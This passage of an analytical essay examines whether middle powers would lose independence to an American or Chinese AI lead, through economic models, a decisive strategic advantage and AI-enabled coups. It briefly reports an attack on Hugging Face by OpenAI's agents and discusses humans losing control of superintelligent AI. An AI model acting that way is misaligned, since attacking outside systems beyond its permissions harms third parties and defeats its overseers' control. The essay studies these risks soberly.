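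### Governments that nobody has elected yet

Calling the United States friendly means predicting how its future governments will behave. Americans will elect a new president in November 2028. If the US had the lead that Anthropic wants by then, the winner would soon decide how to use it.

The longer the lead lasts, the harder it is to predict whether the leading country will stay friendly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that any given administration would use an overwhelming advantage to dominate its allies. Over five four-year terms, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The 10% is made up, and the calculation assumes that the terms are independent, which isn't quite true. But allies would need every elected administration to be friendly for as long as they were unable to refuse its demands.

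Some critics think the forecast has already failed. A writer in the magazine Current Affairs accuses Amodei of sorting the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while the American government invades one country and tries to starve another. The article is polemical, but Ikenberry, a scholar who admires the American-led order, raised a similar worry in 2017, during Trump's first term, when he wrote that the United States had begun to sabotage the order it had created. Leicht and his Carnegie Endowment colleague Sam Winter-Levy made a more limited point to Business Standard, saying that access to advanced AI in countries like the UK and Germany, both American allies, "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing".

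The natural reply is that the US only has to be better than China. Americans, unlike the Chinese, can vote out a government that abuses its power. Jack Clark (2025), another co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that AI systems reflect the societies that build them, so those built in democracies will be better for all of humanity. There is plenty of evidence about how the Chinese government treats its own people. Anthropic's paper describes facial recognition, biometric data collection and surveillance of communications in Xinjiang, and the export of such tools to other autocrats.

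This is a strong reason not to want to live under the Chinese Communist Party, but weaker evidence about how it would use a lead against France. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated" because Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Mateusz found no statement by the Party that it sought world domination through AI, and thought it was mostly interested in specific applications. However, that was in early 2025, and a government with such a plan might not announce it.

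Elections also protect foreigners less than they protect citizens. French people can't vote for the American president, and American voters may reward one who drives hard bargains abroad. Americans could vote out a government that spied on them, but doing so might not help the French.

Defenders of an American lead could instead follow Ikenberry and ask the US to accept binding limits on its power early, while it still needs its allies. Amodei's coalition could partly achieve this if its members really did share chips and manufacture their own defences. The Netherlands would have more influence over the terms now, while everyone needs ASML's machines, than after another country learned to do without them. But the allies would then be relying less on American friendliness than on their own ability to refuse cooperation.

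### Who would control the leading country

Elections matter only if the winners end up in charge. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, an organisation that researches the transition to advanced AI, argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize a state, including an established democracy. People who take power illegally have always needed help from soldiers, officials and technicians, and enough refusals can stop them. If AI systems could do that work and obeyed whoever controlled them, the group would need fewer people to cooperate. The group might be a head of government and a few loyalists, some military officers or the managers of an AI company.

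Several people who build AI share the concern. Amodei worries about having too few "fingers on the button" of an automated army. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two main risks of AI, according to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*. (The other is that humans lose control of AI systems.)

How bad a coup in the United States would be for other countries depends on how far ahead the US was in AI. If several countries had similar AI, the coup would be a catastrophe for Americans and a serious danger to their neighbours. If the US had a decisive strategic advantage, whoever seized the government would inherit it, and no outside power could resist them. That would be a catastrophe for most states and perhaps for humanity. A bigger American lead therefore offers more protection against China but makes a coup in the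 US more dangerous. The race could also make a coup more likely, because a government in a hurry has reason to concentrate the best systems in one secret project, where few people can see what the systems will obey.

Amodei wants courts or a legal panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons. He also wants a ban on using those weapons at home and a right for people facing government action to use AI as capable as the government's. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check their systems for hidden loyalties and that no small group have exclusive access to the most powerful ones. These proposals are sensible, but other countries can't rely on them until the US adopts them, and even then a later government could weaken them.

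Another reply is that a small group already controls the Chinese state, so a decisive Chinese lead would produce a similar result without a coup. I think this is the best argument for preferring a decisive American lead to a decisive Chinese one.

 It says less against a world in which nobody has a decisive lead.

In such a world, several democracies might have frontier AI, and if a group seized control of one democracy, the others could resist it. Amodei objects that a balance of power might leave the world divided into spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each power free to repress its own people. A balance would do little for people in China. It would do more for France, but only if France or a close partner had AI good enough to affect the balance. Chips, American products and a place in the supply chain would not by themselves give France that influence.

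## The view that other countries would lose their independence

In 2018 Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing, predicted that some countries would have "no choice but to become a vassal state" to the United States or China. A vassal was a lord who kept his own land but owed obedience to a stronger lord. Lee expected poor countries to hand over their data and obey in exchange for help feeding their people. Chavez (2023), in *Vassals vs. Rivals*, answered that more countries were competing in AI than Lee had expected. The Emirates had built Falcon, a language model that reportedly matched other good ones, and the French company Mistral had raised 105 million euros four weeks after its founding. But Chavez allowed that the US and China might still pull away and leave everyone else competing in name only, which is roughly what happened with frontier models.

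People who share Lee's fear today imagine it coming true in one of two ways, and each would need different evidence. In the gradual version, other countries come to depend so heavily on the leader's AI that refusing its demands would do them too much harm. This version doesn't require anyone to invent a superhuman AI or set out to rule the world. In the total version, one country's AI becomes so powerful so quickly that it could overpower all the others, whether or not they depended on it.

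### How dependence could grow

The gradual version comes mostly from Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay about the 193 countries that have no frontier AI developer. He assumes that AI keeps improving, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that AI comes to determine which countries are rich and powerful. He then argues in five steps that this would lead other countries to lose their independence.

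Firms everywhere come to need frontier AI much as they need electricity. A second-best model would be good enough for many jobs. But in some work, such as financial trading or defence against hackers, AI systems compete with each other, so how good a model has to be depends on how good the opponent's is. A French bank can't rely on last year's model if criminals attack it with this year's. In an earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, Leicht makes the same point about countries defending themselves against AI-driven attacks.

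Access to AI is then rationed, for three reasons. Developers want to stop competitors from training cheap copies on their models' answers, a practice called distillation. Developers and the US government also want to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile states. And there may not be enough computing power to serve everyone who wants to buy. Each is a reason to serve trusted customers first, most of whom are American. In May 2026, Leicht predicted on his blog, *Threading the Needle*, that access would soon be "scarce and selective". About a month later, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

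The lead also compounds. Leicht concedes that a few months' lead in research matters little if it takes 24 months to get a new product off the production line. But if automated factories could do it in two months, a four-month lead would put American firms two product generations ahead. They could patent discoveries before Europeans made them, and use what they learned from each generation to design the next. AI companies can also use their best models to build better ones, while forbidding competitors to use them that way. Leicht expects openly released models to fall further behind, because their developers have learned what to build by watching the leading companies, and will see less if those companies keep their best models private. The argument depends heavily on how much AI progress speeds up further AI progress, which is disputed.

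Meanwhile, other countries have less to offer in trade. Leicht imagines Japan still selling machines and Italy still selling Milanese suits, but to a much larger economy, where they compete with AI-made products that are almost as good and far cheaper. Their exports buy a shrinking share of what the world produces.

Finally, European countries can no longer refuse American demands. By this stage their economies run on American models and import many goods made by AI, while the US buys little from Europe that it couldn't do without. Leicht doubts that a European government could do much if the US then wanted its country's land, a military base or a natural resource. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be hard to keep regarding European countries as "sovereign nations in a relevant sense".

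Leicht accepts Reed's point about living standards. He agrees that growth and innovation usually start out being good for the world, and in his essay the people on the periphery live longer, richer and more leisured lives than they do now. But they lose any say in what happens to them. This is the third step on the ladder of outcomes, loss of autonomy, and most states would end up there.

He also thinks foreigners have more to fear than the American workers who worry about losing their jobs to AI. Americans can vote for a government that taxes AI companies and shares out the money, or that stops those companies from automating certain jobs. A laid-off translator in Lyon can vote only for a French government, which has no frontier developer to tax.

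Making AI safe would not solve this problem, because a safe AI system does what its owner wants, and the owner would be an American company under American law. Leicht suggests that the danger to other countries may even grow as AI turns out better for the people who build it.

### What the leader would still need

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that other countries would have little left to bargain with. A country can still sell land, bases and minerals. If the US wanted a base in Portugal, Portugal could name a price, and a richer US could afford to pay more. Portugal would lose its autonomy only if the US could make refusing more harmful to it than agreeing.

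Leicht gives a reason to think that one country's dominance in AI could make others lose their independence. Suppose that breaking off trade would cost the US and a country with a $3 trillion economy $300 billion a year each. That is about 1% of American output, but 10% of the other country's. If American output grew tenfold and nothing else changed, the loss would fall to about 0.1% for the US and stay at 10% for the other country. The US could then threaten to stop trading over quite small matters.

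These invented figures leave out how hard the lost goods are to replace. A country that loses the only machines able to make its chips loses far more than their price, whereas it could replace a billion dollars' worth of suits with other suits. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that most of the factories, hospitals, laboratories and other things AI has to work with are outside the United States. Judging by shares of world output, the proportion is very roughly three quarters. The post adds that companies that invent general-purpose technologies often keep only a small fraction of the gains, and that several AI companies selling similar products might undercut each other.

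Even if other countries earned a good deal from AI, that wouldn't by itself give them leverage. A German manufacturer that doubled its profits with American AI would have more to lose if the US government cut off access. Germany would have leverage only if it made something the Americans needed and couldn't soon replace.

Leicht thinks one country's dominance in AI might lead others to lose their independence. He describes a robot factory that works closely with an American model. The model generates a design, the factory builds it, sensors record what went wrong, and the model revises the design. He suspects that such a factory is almost as hard to create as the model, and he expects these factories to be scarce. His pessimism about the default outcome therefore depends on relative speed, since other countries lose their independence if the leader can replace what it gets from them faster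 than they can replace its AI.

### The quarrel over dependence

As a remedy, Leicht proposes that middle powers tie themselves more closely to the American AI industry, so that each side depends on the other. A country would begin by building data centres for American developers, who are short of computing power. In return, it would ask for every new model to go on sale there on the same day as in the US. He told 80,000 Hours that a good offer would be a data centre that is ready within one to two years and draws a gigawatt, about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces.

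Leicht would rather sign such deals with companies than with the US government, which can go back on a deal because of a quarrel about something else. When the United Kingdom was negotiating a technology agreement with the US, the Americans brought food safety standards into the talks in December 2025. Leicht argues that if the contract were with Anthropic, the company would have a reason to lobby Washington on Britain's behalf.

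The country would then adapt its factories to work with American models, and stop foreign investors from buying them before their owners understood what they were worth. Leicht cites Prometheus, a Jeff Bezos company that aims to buy industrial firms and refit them for AI. A family that sold its factory for a few billion dollars would feel lucky, but its country might have lost one of the few assets that could give it a stake in an AI economy.

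Leicht admits that this path means "deeply entrenched technological dependence" and a degree of submission to the United States, but he thinks attempts at self-sufficiency would turn out worse. If a government makes its firms use a weaker domestic model, their products become more expensive or worse, and it has to protect those firms from foreign competition too. South Korea and Taiwan protected young industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, whereas Europe would be opening up to an economy that had been growing faster than its own.

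The alternative is for middle powers to build a frontier model together. Leicht roughly estimates that this would cost $500 billion over four years, and he expects the cost to rise by at least $100 billion with each six months of delay. His ideal coalition consists of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. For them, $125 billion a year would be about a third of 1% of their combined output. They would pay in all the money on the first day, so that nobody could pull out later, and give it to a company that worked like an American AI lab. Each government would deal with the company through a single official who understood the technology. The governments would have to fund the model as they fund warplanes, without expecting a profit.

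Leicht doesn't expect the joint project to happen. Britain, Japan and South Korea are fairly content with their separate arrangements with Washington, the US could retaliate with tariffs or withhold intelligence, and he can't think of a treasury that would happily pay its share. Aiming for a model a few months behind the best wouldn't help either, because if a lead of a few months compounds, the follower needs the frontier model itself. He concedes that a joint project is the only certain protection if frontier AI matters as much as he fears, so his own preferred remedy depends on it mattering somewhat less or on the Americans being reasonable. *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht's essay on the joint project, praises the essay but raises the concern that it could become a case for doing nothing.

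Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for Europe to build its own digital infrastructure, raises a different objection. In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (October 2026), she describes the closer integration Leicht recommends as "Vassalage with a bow on top". She agrees that Europe's strength lies in its industry and that AI could make that industry much more productive, but she asks whose computers the AI runs on and who keeps the profits.

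Caffarra gave her reasoning most clearly a month later, in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*. The side with more bargaining power gets most of the profit, and bargaining power depends on what each side could do if it walked away. A German toolmaker can choose among several models before it signs a contract, but it can't easily leave once it has rebuilt its plant around one of them. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If switching would cost the toolmaker 40 million euros, the supplier can raise its price by almost that much without losing the toolmaker. A contract might forbid this, but Caffarra thinks contracts are almost never enforceable over the long term, because circumstances change and the parties have to renegotiate. By then the supplier may also have seen the toolmaker's trade secrets, customer contracts and profit margins.

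Caffarra thinks Europe has made this mistake before. European firms built businesses on American search engines and app stores, believing that app stores and developers depended on each other equally. But there were two stores and two million apps, so no single developer had much bargaining power. Manufacturers could easily end up in the same position if thousands of them dealt separately with a few AI companies.

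Leicht's partial answer is that the American side would also have sunk money into the arrangement. He argues that the US would find it hard to go back on a deal if that meant giving up computing power it had already paid for and was using. This probably protects a country against losing access altogether better than it protects against a price rise, because a company can keep its data centre running and still charge the toolmaker more. The protection also weakens as the chips in the data centre age, unless the company keeps replacing them.

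The Emirates have tried a deal of this kind, but observers disagree about how much bargaining power they had. Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks the Emirates used their money and energy supplies to win substantial concessions, and calls them "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Leicht thinks they could not ask for much.

Caffarra and Leicht both think Europe could lose its independence, and disagree mainly about how good the alternatives to American models are. Leicht believes no alternative will be good enough, so Europe will depend on the US and should try to make the dependence mutual. Caffarra believes openly released models, many of them Chinese, have narrowed the gap enough for Europe to build on them. In her view, Europe would give up its best bargaining position by tying its factories to American companies. She found the fear of losing access to American models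 "a bit hysterical". That fear had spread in June, after a group of AI researchers published *Europe 2031*, a fictional account of the continent's decline. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?*, Washington's order to Anthropic came within days, though in the story such a step does not come until 2029.

If open models stay a few months behind and a few months matter little, Caffarra's argument is the stronger one. If the gap widens, European firms would be left with inferior tools and might depend on Chinese companies to keep releasing them. Her plan would also have to survive American opposition. She told the Italian news site Key4Biz, in *Caffarra (Eurostack): Un pacco il pacchetto EU su sovranità digitale*, that the European Commission had dropped rules favouring European suppliers partly because the US threatened new tariffs. This is the account of a campaigner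 who wanted those rules, and she also blames disagreements among the EU's 27 members. But if she is right, Europe already finds it hard to refuse the United States, before AI has much changed either economy.

Other positions fall between theirs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that middle powers agree to buy from one another, which would give their own companies reliable customers. It also recommends that they work within American-led groups such as Pax Silica where interests coincide, and build independent capacity where they don't. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a country with no frontier developer can't regulate how companies build a model, but if its market is large enough, it can influence how they sell the model and what they have to prove about it first. Leicht thinks attempts to restrain frontier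 developers in this way never achieved much and now do harm.

### A decisive strategic advantage

If the loss of independence were total, the terms of a factory's contract would hardly matter. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at practically everything, would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thought this depended on how long the last stage of progress would take compared with the leading project's head start over its competitors.

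A six-month lead over the next project could matter enormously or hardly at all, depending on how long it takes to get from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If it takes three months, the leader finishes before the runner-up has begun. If it takes twenty years, the runner-up stays close behind and has plenty of time to copy or steal what the leader has learned. The leading project might belong to a company, in which case its country would dominate only if the government controlled the company.

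The closest historical case Bostrom discusses is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. He suggests that the US could perhaps have kept it by threatening or attacking any country that tried to build the bomb, but it chose not to. Bostrom considers why a government might hold back, including the cost and the risk of failure, though an advantage from superintelligence could make both much smaller.

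One route to such an advantage is military. Nuclear weapons protect a country from conquest only if enough of them would survive a first strike and reach their targets. France always keeps at least one of its four ballistic-missile submarines at sea for this reason. If AI helped a rival to track the submarines, disable the systems that command them or shoot down nearly all their missiles, France could no longer rely on its deterrent. A rival with AI researchers that worked thousands of times faster than people might develop several such weapons before anyone else understood them. Nobody has shown that this is possible. Physics, as well as intelligence, limits how easily a quiet submarine can be found in a large ocean, and a defence that stops 95% of missiles may still let through enough to destroy several cities.

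The other route is economic. A country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone, and could then build more weapons than all the others combined. If the US grew by 30% a year and every other country by 3%, its share of world output would rise from 26% to 90% in about fourteen years. No large economy has grown nearly that fast, so this depends on AI and robots being able to build more of themselves with little human labour. Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks one country could outgrow the rest in this way, and Sytsma's RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models how a temporary lead in AGI could turn into lasting economic dominance.

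A military breakthrough might give other countries no warning. Dominance gained by economic means would take longer, and other countries would see it coming. They could form alliances, restrict exports or threaten war while they still had the means.

### What the race would mean for middle powers

In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and colleagues (2025) try to work out what governments would do if AI advanced quickly and no international agreement restrained them. They find the race alarming, as might be expected given that Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, but their reasoning is easy to follow and check.

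They begin with the claim that access to AI would matter so much that it would outweigh nearly everything else about a country. Once AI does most of the work of AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow. Both superpowers see this and put the resources of the state behind their programmes. The authors expect the race to end in one of three ways:

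- One country wins a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
- The superpowers go to war, because the one that is behind attacks.
- People lose control of a powerful AI system, which leads to human extinction or leaves humanity permanently powerless.

The country that was behind would start the war because it had no reason to wait. If its leaders could see or predict their rival's progress, they would conclude that they would lose everything unless they destroyed the rival's programme soon. Openness about AI research, which usually reassures other governments, could therefore provoke an attack in this situation.

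Middle powers fare badly in all three. Amadori and colleagues doubt that these countries could build a competitive superintelligence or force the superpowers to stop. They think a superpower could build its own supply chain in a few years, so the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could only delay the race by withholding chips and the machines that make them. France and the United Kingdom could threaten to use their nuclear weapons, but AI research advances in small steps, with no clear line to cross. A French president would have to decide that one more training run justified a nuclear war, and the Americans and Chinese would probably doubt that he meant it.

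A middle power's remaining option is to ally with one of the superpowers and hope it wins. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager". It succeeds only if the ally wins the AI race, avoids a devastating war and keeps control of what it builds. Even then, the middle power has given up its autonomy, because it would have no recourse if its ally later violated its sovereignty. People who want France to back a friendly American lead are recommending this wager, because they think a democratic ally is unlikely to abuse its position.

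The scenarios depend on the claim that AI outweighs everything else. If factories, minerals, nuclear weapons or public opinion still limited what the leader could do, its lead might grow without ever becoming decisive. It is also unclear whether the superpowers see themselves as competing for domination. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, neither has clearly said what winning would mean. Military victory is one of three competing ideas of winning, and both governments are divided about how likely the race is to end in a military contest.

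Amadori and colleagues find the future harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate AI research. They still expect middle powers to lose diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. This is close to Leicht's argument, so someone who doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence can reject the prediction of a total loss of independence and still have reason to worry about a gradual one.

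### A winner that can't control its own AI

The possibility of losing control of AI casts doubt on the idea that any country would win. An AI system able to overpower every other state could probably overpower the state that built it. If its developers failed to give it the aims they intended and could not correct it afterwards, the United States would be as much at the mercy of the AI as France, and the result would be a catastrophe for humanity.

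A government that races because it expects superintelligence to let it dominate the world has to believe that the AI would be powerful enough to defeat every army on earth. It also has to believe that its engineers could keep the AI obedient on the first attempt, with a rival close behind. The more decisive the advantage it expects, the more confident it needs to be that it can control the AI.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is some evidence that developers don't fully control the systems they have now. It doesn't prove that they would fail with a superintelligence, since methods of control may improve along with the AI. But a far more capable system would give them fewer chances to learn from mistakes, and a country in a race might not use the time it had. People who think control is close to impossible should not expect any country to dominate for long, though those who think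 it will be fairly easy still can.

Middle powers would bear this risk with no say in how carefully the Americans or the Chinese tested their systems. The risk also makes it harder to advise them. Leicht wants them to build data centres for American developers, and on his blog he has called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". That may be good advice for a country whose main worry is that Washington will cut off its supply. But if Amadori and colleagues are right about where the race leads, those data centres would help speed it up, and France would do better to use its remaining leverage to get both superpowers to stop.

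## Whether an early lead grows or fades

People who fear that other countries will lose their independence expect the leader's head start to grow. Those who expect only an inequality think other countries will copy the leader's inventions before they make much difference.

### What a fixed lead is worth

How much a fixed lead is worth depends on how fast both economies are growing. If they follow the same path some months apart, the leader's output exceeds the follower's by these amounts:

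| Growth of both economies | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead | Leader's advantage with a thirteen-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1% | 2% |
| 30% a year | 14% | 33% |
| Output doubles every year | 41% | 112% |
| Output doubles every month | 64 times the output | 8,192 times the output |

At today's growth rates, a six-month lead would barely show in the national accounts. If output doubled every year, the same lead would create a gap larger than the present difference in output per head between the United States and Western Europe.

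But the figures in each row don't change over time. If both economies double every year and one has a six-month lead, the leader is 41% ahead now and will still be 41% ahead in ten years. The ratio between them increases only if growth speeds up or the lead lengthens.

These are leads of whole economies, and a lead in AI models is only one part of them. If French hospitals got a new model six months after American ones and then took two years longer to reorganise around it, the wait for the model would account for only a fifth of the total delay.

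### Davidson's argument for outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) that growth could speed up enough for one country to leave all the others behind without fighting anyone. He describes the piece as speculative.

Economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. A country can spend its output on more machines, but it can't easily buy more workers, and this limits how fast it grows. With AGI and good robots it could buy workers too. They would produce more output, which would pay for more workers, and growth would get faster and faster. (Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.)

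He illustrates this with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. Here is what happens to two countries that start with outputs of 4 and 1, if k is 0.01 and they don't trade or copy each other's technology:

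| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4% | 1 | 1% | 4 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 6.7% | 1.1 | 1.1% | 6 |
| 20 | 20 | 20% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 16 |
| 24 | 100 | 100% | 1.3 | 1.3% | 76 |

In year 25 the equation gives the leader infinite output, so some physical limit would have to slow it down before then.

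In this example, the follower stays 75 years behind the leader, because it reaches an output of 4 in year 75 and then repeats the leader's path exactly. The ratio between their outputs grows so large only because growth speeds up.

Davidson then considers four objections, the first of which is trade. Countries that trade grow more like a single economy, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. If the US tried to grow alone with its quarter of world output, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would first need more than half of world output. He thinks the US might get there, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would put the US at about 70%. The US and its allies together are already above half, so much would depend on whether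 a country like France was in the bloc.

Another objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Without the Netherlands, for example, the US would have to rediscover what ASML knows about making chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. This assumes that every country loses the same proportion of its output. If the leader depended more on imported chipmaking machines than others did on its software, its share could fall below half. Davidson thinks the leader would more likely withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

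Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, which is that technology spreads to other countries. A country behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leader had to work for, as Japan and South Korea did after 1945. AI seems especially easy to copy. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how the results improved with more computing. Davidson thinks this graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Competitors can also train on the answers of any model on sale, and take chips and robots apart to see how they work.

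American companies would also have commercial reasons to help technology spread. Someone still has to build the robots that AI designs, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. Davidson expects workers in German factories to follow instructions from American AI systems to make better machines, which would then build the next generation, also in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban sales that make Americans richer, including sales to friendly democracies. He can imagine such a ban if a small group seized power in the US, or if the US and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

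The last objection is that outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100, each with an equal share of output, can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Countries might foresee this and refuse to start. Davidson suspects that a single country's government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away, and that a common ideology could hold a bloc together, though the bloc's junior members might doubt this.

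He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He isn't sure any country would make that effort.

Whether a lead grows also depends heavily on how fast machines can build more machines. Davidson asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with $1 trillion of machines and buildings and a nine-month lead in AI would end up with $512 trillion if its capital doubled every month, more than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If its capital doubled once a year, which is his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would end up with $1.7 trillion. He would bet against a company managing it, though he later added that it seemed more plausible than he had first thought.

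### Whether copying would keep up

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, replied that Davidson expects too much from diffusion. Engineers need months or years to reverse-engineer a competitor's product and start producing their own version. If AI makes the leader's progress a hundred times faster while human engineers in other countries still work at their usual speed, a copy that takes them six months will be fifty years out of date by the standards of ordinary progress.

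He also expects spying to become much harder. Today thousands of people know how frontier models work, and other companies can hire or bribe them. If AI systems did the research inside a data centre, hardly any people would know how the models work.

Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because a copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed this would be true if Germany, France and Brazil had AI about as good as the leader's, but he doubted they would have it in time. Davidson accepted that six-month-old AI might be too weak for this during an intelligence explosion. He still thought Germany might catch up if the leader's rapid software progress ended before its factories had multiplied very far.

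So they disagree more about access than about copying. If France can use the newest American models for engineering, its engineers can use them to study American products. American companies would have reason to forbid that use, and the US government might too. With only older models, France could fall behind quickly in such a world, even though the same delay does it little harm today.

### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

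Sytsma tried to work out when a temporary lead fades and when it turns into a decisive economic advantage. His model has two competing economies and follows three gaps between them:

- The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how widely their economies use it.
- The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and power available to run it.

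In his model, the gaps in deployment and hardware always shrink on their own, because late adopters catch up and competitors build hardware of their own. The technology gap may also shrink, because followers copy the leader. But the gaps also affect each other, because a country with better AI uses more of it, and that use produces data and experience that improve the AI further.

Once the initial head start is over, and if there is plenty of hardware, the model comes down to two lines:

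Yearly change in the technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

Yearly change in the deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

When followers copy, a is negative. If a were −0.14 and nothing else mattered, the technology gap would halve about every five years. The number b stands for learning from use, and c stands for the extra use that better AI brings. The number d is negative because a market eventually fills up.

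If a and d are both negative, the lead grows when b × c is larger than a × d, meaning that the feedback between learning and use outweighs copying and market saturation. For example, if a and d are both −0.2, a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is only 0.01, and two equal gaps would shrink by 10% a year. If b and c are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, and the same gaps would initially grow by 70% a year.

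A country needs computers to run AI, so a shortage of chips slows the growth of an early lead. The lead may still grow, because the richer country can buy more chips, run more AI, learn more from it and become richer again. Sytsma finds that this loop can make a lead permanent even if technology spreads to the follower and nobody has an intelligence explosion.

In an intelligence explosion, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. The technology gap therefore adds to its own growth (a is positive), and in the version of the model with plenty of hardware, the lead always grows.

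Sytsma doesn't know the true values, so he ran the model 4,000 times with numbers drawn at random from wide ranges. He gave the leader head starts of different lengths and let investment respond either quickly or slowly. Each range in the table runs from one assumption about investment to the other:

| Length of the head start | Runs in which the lead fades | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap within 20 years |
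|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

To become a hundred times richer than the follower in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the runs that fit neither column, the lead keeps growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader is only about 30% richer on average. That would be a familiar sort of inequality. These runs and the ones in which the lead fades together make up about half of the total.

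A longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but hardly changes how often the lead fades. Slow investment mostly delays a growing gap. A hundredfold gap appears in 2,024 runs, and 96% of those include an intelligence explosion. Of the others, 80 result from reinvestment in hardware and only two from learning and use alone.

### What the follower could do about it

Sytsma also examines what happens if the follower fights back once the leader is five times as rich. The most forceful policy he considers, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies it needs to expand. Middle powers that make chipmaking machines or memory would have to take part in a policy like this if they wanted to stop a runaway leader.

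If there is an intelligence explosion, even the strong version prevents a hundredfold gap within 20 years in only 12% of cases. When it fails, it delays the gap by a little over a year on average. Without an intelligence explosion, it prevents the gap in 93% of cases. A milder policy of trying to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets succeeds, at full strength, in about 1% of cases with an intelligence explosion and 19% without one.

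Acting earlier helps the follower. Strong denial that begins while the gap is still small prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in the intelligence-explosion cases. But the follower then has to act before it can be sure it needs to, and the model doesn't include how the leader might respond.

### Why the simulation results are not probabilities

Sytsma warns against treating his results as forecasts, including the table's 39 to 62% chance that one country becomes a hundred times richer than its rival. The way he chose his numbers shows why.

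He draws the parameter a, which determines whether a technology lead reinforces itself, from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Because 62.5% of that range is above zero, about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assume an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500 or so.

The simulated chance of a hundredfold gap depends mostly on the reader's own view of an intelligence explosion. From the same runs, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology lead feeds itself would get about a 13% chance of such a gap, and someone who thinks the chance is 90% would get about 70%.

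The top of the range also depends on several estimates. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that software improvements advance AI as much every six months as a doubling of computing power would. They think automating AI research could make this three to six times faster. Sytsma uses a speed-up of four and assumes that half of the software progress matters for the wider economy and that followers cannot copy a quarter of the leader's extra progress. This gives about 0.5. The quarter is a simplifying assumption, and Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about how large this share would be. If followers could copy all of the extra progress, the calculation would give zero.

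The model probably exaggerates the gap in other ways too, because it has no trade in goods and doesn't let copying speed up as the follower falls further behind. Sytsma says allowing for this would turn some cases of endless divergence into very large but finite gaps. He also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it.

His finding about mechanisms survives these criticisms. A lead can reinforce itself through investment alone, but in most of his runs it does so slowly or not at all. Nearly all the extreme outcomes depend on AI speeding up AI research in a way that followers can't copy.

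### How far behind China is

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. American companies have kept that lead with roughly 16 times as much computing power as Chinese companies have. A French firm that lost access to American AI could currently download a Chinese model about half a year behind.

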